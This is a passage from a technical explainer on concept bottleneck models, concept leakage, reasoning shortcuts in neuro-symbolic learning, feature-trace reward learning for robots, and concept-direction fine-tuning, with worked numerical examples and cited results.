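$$\sum_i\Big[L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i),c_{ij}\big)\Big],$$

where $L_Y$ measures errors on the label, $L_{C_j}$ measures errors on concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concepts. Sequential training fits $g$ to the concept labels first and then fits $f$ to the concepts that $g$ predicts. Independent training instead fits $f$ to the true concepts.

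Koh and colleagues tested this on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Arthritis severity runs from 0 to 3, and the table gives the typical error (root mean square).

| | Arthritis severity, error | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
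| Same network without concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck improved results slightly on the knee task but reduced accuracy somewhat on the bird task. It also made the concepts much easier to read from the network. Linear probes on the ordinary bird network got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, while the bottleneck models got about 3% wrong. The ordinary network may have encoded some attributes in a way that a linear probe can't read, but in the bottleneck models, training on concept labels made the attributes available to the next layer.

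Koh and colleagues then pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the joint bottleneck model still misclassified 48.2%. They attribute the difference to attributes that species share. Several species have black wings, for example, so black wings appear on several backgrounds, which makes the background a poor guide to wing colour. But they don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to improve robustness.

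A doctor can also correct a bottleneck model while using it. Replacing two predicted concepts with their true values lowered the typical error on the knee data from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

### What concept labels cost

Ten extra labels per X-ray sounds expensive, but a radiologist who is already looking at the image may need little more time to provide them. They can also save training examples. On the knees, the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. For a linear model in which the label depends only on the concepts, Koh and colleagues show that, with plenty of data,

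$$\frac{\text{excess error with independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error without}}\le 1-\frac{1-k/d}{1+\sigma_C^2/\sigma_Y^2}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of concepts, $d$ is the number of input elements, and $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ are the noise in the concepts and in the label. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input elements and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the label, the bound is 0.1. The saving disappears if the concept labels are much noisier than the label.

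More recent bottleneck models can do without concept labels for each example. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) attributes this to models that match images with text, mainly CLIP. A developer can name a concept in words and score each image by how well it matches them. This takes much less work than labeling each example, but the concept comes from CLIP, so the method can't supply one that CLIP lacks.

### When the concept score is itself a proxy

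Naming a unit in the network "Reds come first" doesn't ensure that it detects word order. If $g$ is a bag-of-words model restricted to the highlighted clause, the unit will detect the word "easily" despite its name.

The same can happen when the network could learn the real concept. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave all training images of a species the same attribute labels, to remove noise. A network that recognises a crow from its beak can therefore predict black wings from the beak alone. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found attribution maps for "wing pattern" that covered the whole bird, and maps for "leg colour" that missed the legs. They caution that the attribution methods may have caused these results. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* tested this more directly by changing irrelevant parts of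 the input, and found that many concept predictors responded to the changes.

*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (Heidemann, 2023) reports that a model may learn only one of two highly correlated concepts and predict the other from it. Training a separate model for each concept and giving more weight to images that contain only one of the two gave promising early results. These images serve the same purpose as reports in which "easily" and word order conflict.

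### Scores that carry extra information

A concept score can also be right about the concept and still carry a shortcut to the next stage. Suppose the only concept in a model of the match reports is whether the report mentions a late goal, and late goals are equally common in wins and defeats. The label predictor should then get 50%. But joint training could produce these scores:

| | No "celebrations" | "Celebrations" |
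|---|---|---|
| **No late goal** | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Late goal** | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the model is right about the late goal every time. The label predictor, however, can tell from the exact score whether the report mentions celebrations, and so gets 95% of the results right. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines it for the label in terms of mutual information $I$, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A score $\hat C$ leaks if

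$$I(\hat C;Y)>I(C;Y),$$

where $C$ is the true concept and $Y$ the label. In the example, the true concept gives no information about the result, while the score gives about 0.71 bits out of a possible 1.

Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated leakage by training knee models with only one of the ten concepts. Predictions from the true value of that concept had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten. A single unit meant to represent one clinical sign evidently carried much of the network's information about the arthritis.

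The independent models lacked this advantage because their label predictor had trained only on true concepts, and their errors ranged from 0.58 to 0.79. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) credits Mahinpei and colleagues with showing that leakage also occurs in sequential training, even though the concept predictor never trains on the label. Their paper, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), attributes the problem to concept scores that can take any value between 0 and 1.

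Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 stops extra information from leaking through their exact values, but it can still leak in other ways. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that information can still pass through concepts that are irrelevant to the task, since even a binary unit can encode something other than the concept it is named for. Some models also give the label predictor direct access to the input to make up for concepts missing from the list. This restores accuracy but also lets the predictor use shortcuts outside the listed concepts again.

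Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a unit for "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". The paper measures leakage by comparing how well the learned concepts and the true ones predict the label. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues propose another measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). They tested it mainly on synthetic data and found that the result depends on the classifier used to compute it.

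*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares the leakage of four designs, meaning the extra information about the label, with one training run each. Leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's leakage was low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so low leakage is a good sign only if the predicted label depends on the concepts.

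### Correct sums of misread digits

Some systems combine a network that recognises concepts with a fixed logical rule that turns them into the label. For example, the network reads two handwritten digits and the rule adds them. The only training labels are the sums, on the assumption that the network must recognise the digits to get the sums right.

Suppose the training images show only a 2 with a 5, labelled 7, and a 3 with a 5, labelled 8. If the network reads the three digits as $a$, $b$ and $c$, it needs

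$$a+b=7,\qquad c+b=8.$$

The intended solution is $a=2$, $b=5$, $c=3$, but $a=1$, $b=6$, $c=2$ gives the same sums. With those values, the network would get every training example right but output 3 for 2 plus 3.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut, a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible without matching the true concepts. Unlike in leakage, the scores carry no extra information. Each score stands for exactly one digit, but not the one it is named after. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), systems can perform almost optimally on a task with concepts that don't have their intended meanings.

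The network in this example can represent the right digits, so it lacks only evidence. Either a pair of fives labelled 10 or a single labelled five would force $b=5$, and the other two values would follow. On larger problems, the examples needed are harder to identify. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces the shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and proves that deciding whether a problem has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do either quickly in every case, although many practical cases may be easy.

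### Teaching a robot one feature at a time

The remedies so far rely on someone noticing that the model lacks a concept, but in some settings the learner can detect this from a person's feedback. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020) describes a robot whose reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. When a person pushes the robot's arm onto a different path, the robot normally changes the weights to fit the correction. If none of its features can explain the push, it asks for data about the missing feature.

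Suppose that the robot carries a cup of coffee and has features for the cup's height and its tilt. The person pushes the arm sideways, away from a laptop, and neither feature changes. The procedure then has four steps:

1. The robot detects that its features don't explain the correction.
2. The person moves the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong (the cup is over the laptop) to one where it is weak (the cup is well to the side), and repeats this from other starting points.
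3. The robot learns a function $\phi$ of the raw state, such as the positions of the arm and the laptop, that falls along each of these movements.
4. The robot adds $\phi$ to its features and adjusts the reward to account for the correction.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) calls the movements feature traces. A trace through states $s_1,\dots,s_n$ tells the robot that

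$$\phi(s_1)>\phi(s_2)>\dots>\phi(s_n).$$

A trace of $n$ states contains $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or 45 for ten states, and all of them concern the missing feature. A demonstration of the whole task mixes that feature with everything else the person cares about. In terms of Haug and colleagues' teaching risk, the robot gains a new feature instead of more demonstrations represented with its old ones.

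Bobu and Tomlin compared their method with one that learns the reward from task demonstrations and the raw state, without separate features. They report that their method needed less data and learned rewards that generalised better, in experiments with a physical robot arm and in a user study in simulation.

A correlated feature can cause errors at two points in this procedure. If the sideways push also changes the cup's tilt, the robot can explain the correction by putting more weight on tilt and never query the person about the laptop. If the person raises the cup in every trace while moving it away, $\phi$ may learn height instead of distance, so some traces should keep the cup at the same height. The person also has to know which feature is missing and be able to demonstrate it, which is easier for distance from a laptop than for sarcasm.

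The 2022 paper extends the method to learning from demonstrations collected in advance. In this version, the person teaches each feature separately before teaching the reward that combines them, so no failed correction reveals what is missing.

### Training along internal directions

A person can also give feedback on a direction in a network's activations, such as a concept activation vector. This allows a correction like "ignore colour" even if colour and shape occupy the same pixels. One could, for instance, apply the idea of the gradient penalty to a concept and punish the squared sensitivity

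$$\big(\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $v$ is the direction for the unwanted concept. *Concept Distillation* (2023) likewise uses concepts to improve a model and not only to explain it.

Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It removes unwanted directions from the activations during fine-tuning. With a single direction $v$, this is the same erasure researchers use to test whether a model relies on a concept. Later layers receive only the remaining activations $h'$. If the next step is a linear output with weights $w$, each training example changes $w$ by a multiple of $h'$. Because $h'$ is perpendicular to $v$, training can't change $w$ along $v$, so the changes it makes to the output won't depend on that direction even if someone later restores it.

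In the earlier numerical example, with a proxy of ±10 and a concept of ±1, removing the proxy's direction leaves the error high until the model learns the concept. But the direction has to be accurate. Suppose its cosine with the true direction of the proxy is 0.99, and the concept is perpendicular to both. The signal that remains has a strength of

$$10\sqrt{1-0.99^2}\approx1.41,$$

which is still stronger than the concept's. Contributions to the score grow with the square of the signal, so the proxy would still supply about two thirds of it. Removing several related directions could help, at the risk of removing part of the concept. If the concept's own direction had a cosine of 0.9 with the proxy's, erasing the proxy would leave only 44% of the concept's strength.

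This approach needs only enough examples to find the direction and a way to check what it represents, not a new label for each training example. Like retraining the last layer, it changes how the model uses features it already encodes, but it can't create a new one. If the examples of sarcasm differ from the others mainly in their words of praise, the direction will represent praise, and encouraging the model to use it would strengthen the model's reliance on that proxy.

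### Matching the remedy to the lack

The table shows how each remedy applies to the four ways a model can lack a concept. Its entries are inferred from how the methods work, because the experiments above did not compare all four on the same task.

| | No available function computes it | Present features don't encode it | Encoded faintly | Encoded clearly but unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Edited examples** | Can't help, but expose the failure if the edits leave the proxy alone | Can help if the lower layers train too, perhaps with many edits | Help if there are enough edits | Help with the fewest edits |
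| **Concept labels** | Can't help, and the named unit may learn a proxy | Most direct remedy, if the labels separate the concept from its correlates | Strengthen the signal | Usually more than is needed |
| **Feature traces** | Help if the new feature can use raw inputs that the old ones left out | Teach the feature directly, if a person can demonstrate it | Can provide a stronger version | Not needed |
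| **Internal directions** | No direction to use | No direction to use | Can help by removing a stronger proxy | Can help without new labels for each example |

For the first column, the most reliable remedy is to change the input or the architecture. A bag-of-words model of the match reports, for example, needs only an extra entry for each pair of neighbouring words. "Beat Blues" occurs in every report of a Reds win and in no report of a defeat, so a linear model with this entry can get every result right. Likewise, an entry for "not bad" lets a linear model separate it from "bad". If the sign of fraud is a caller's tone of voice, the model needs the recording as well as the transcript.
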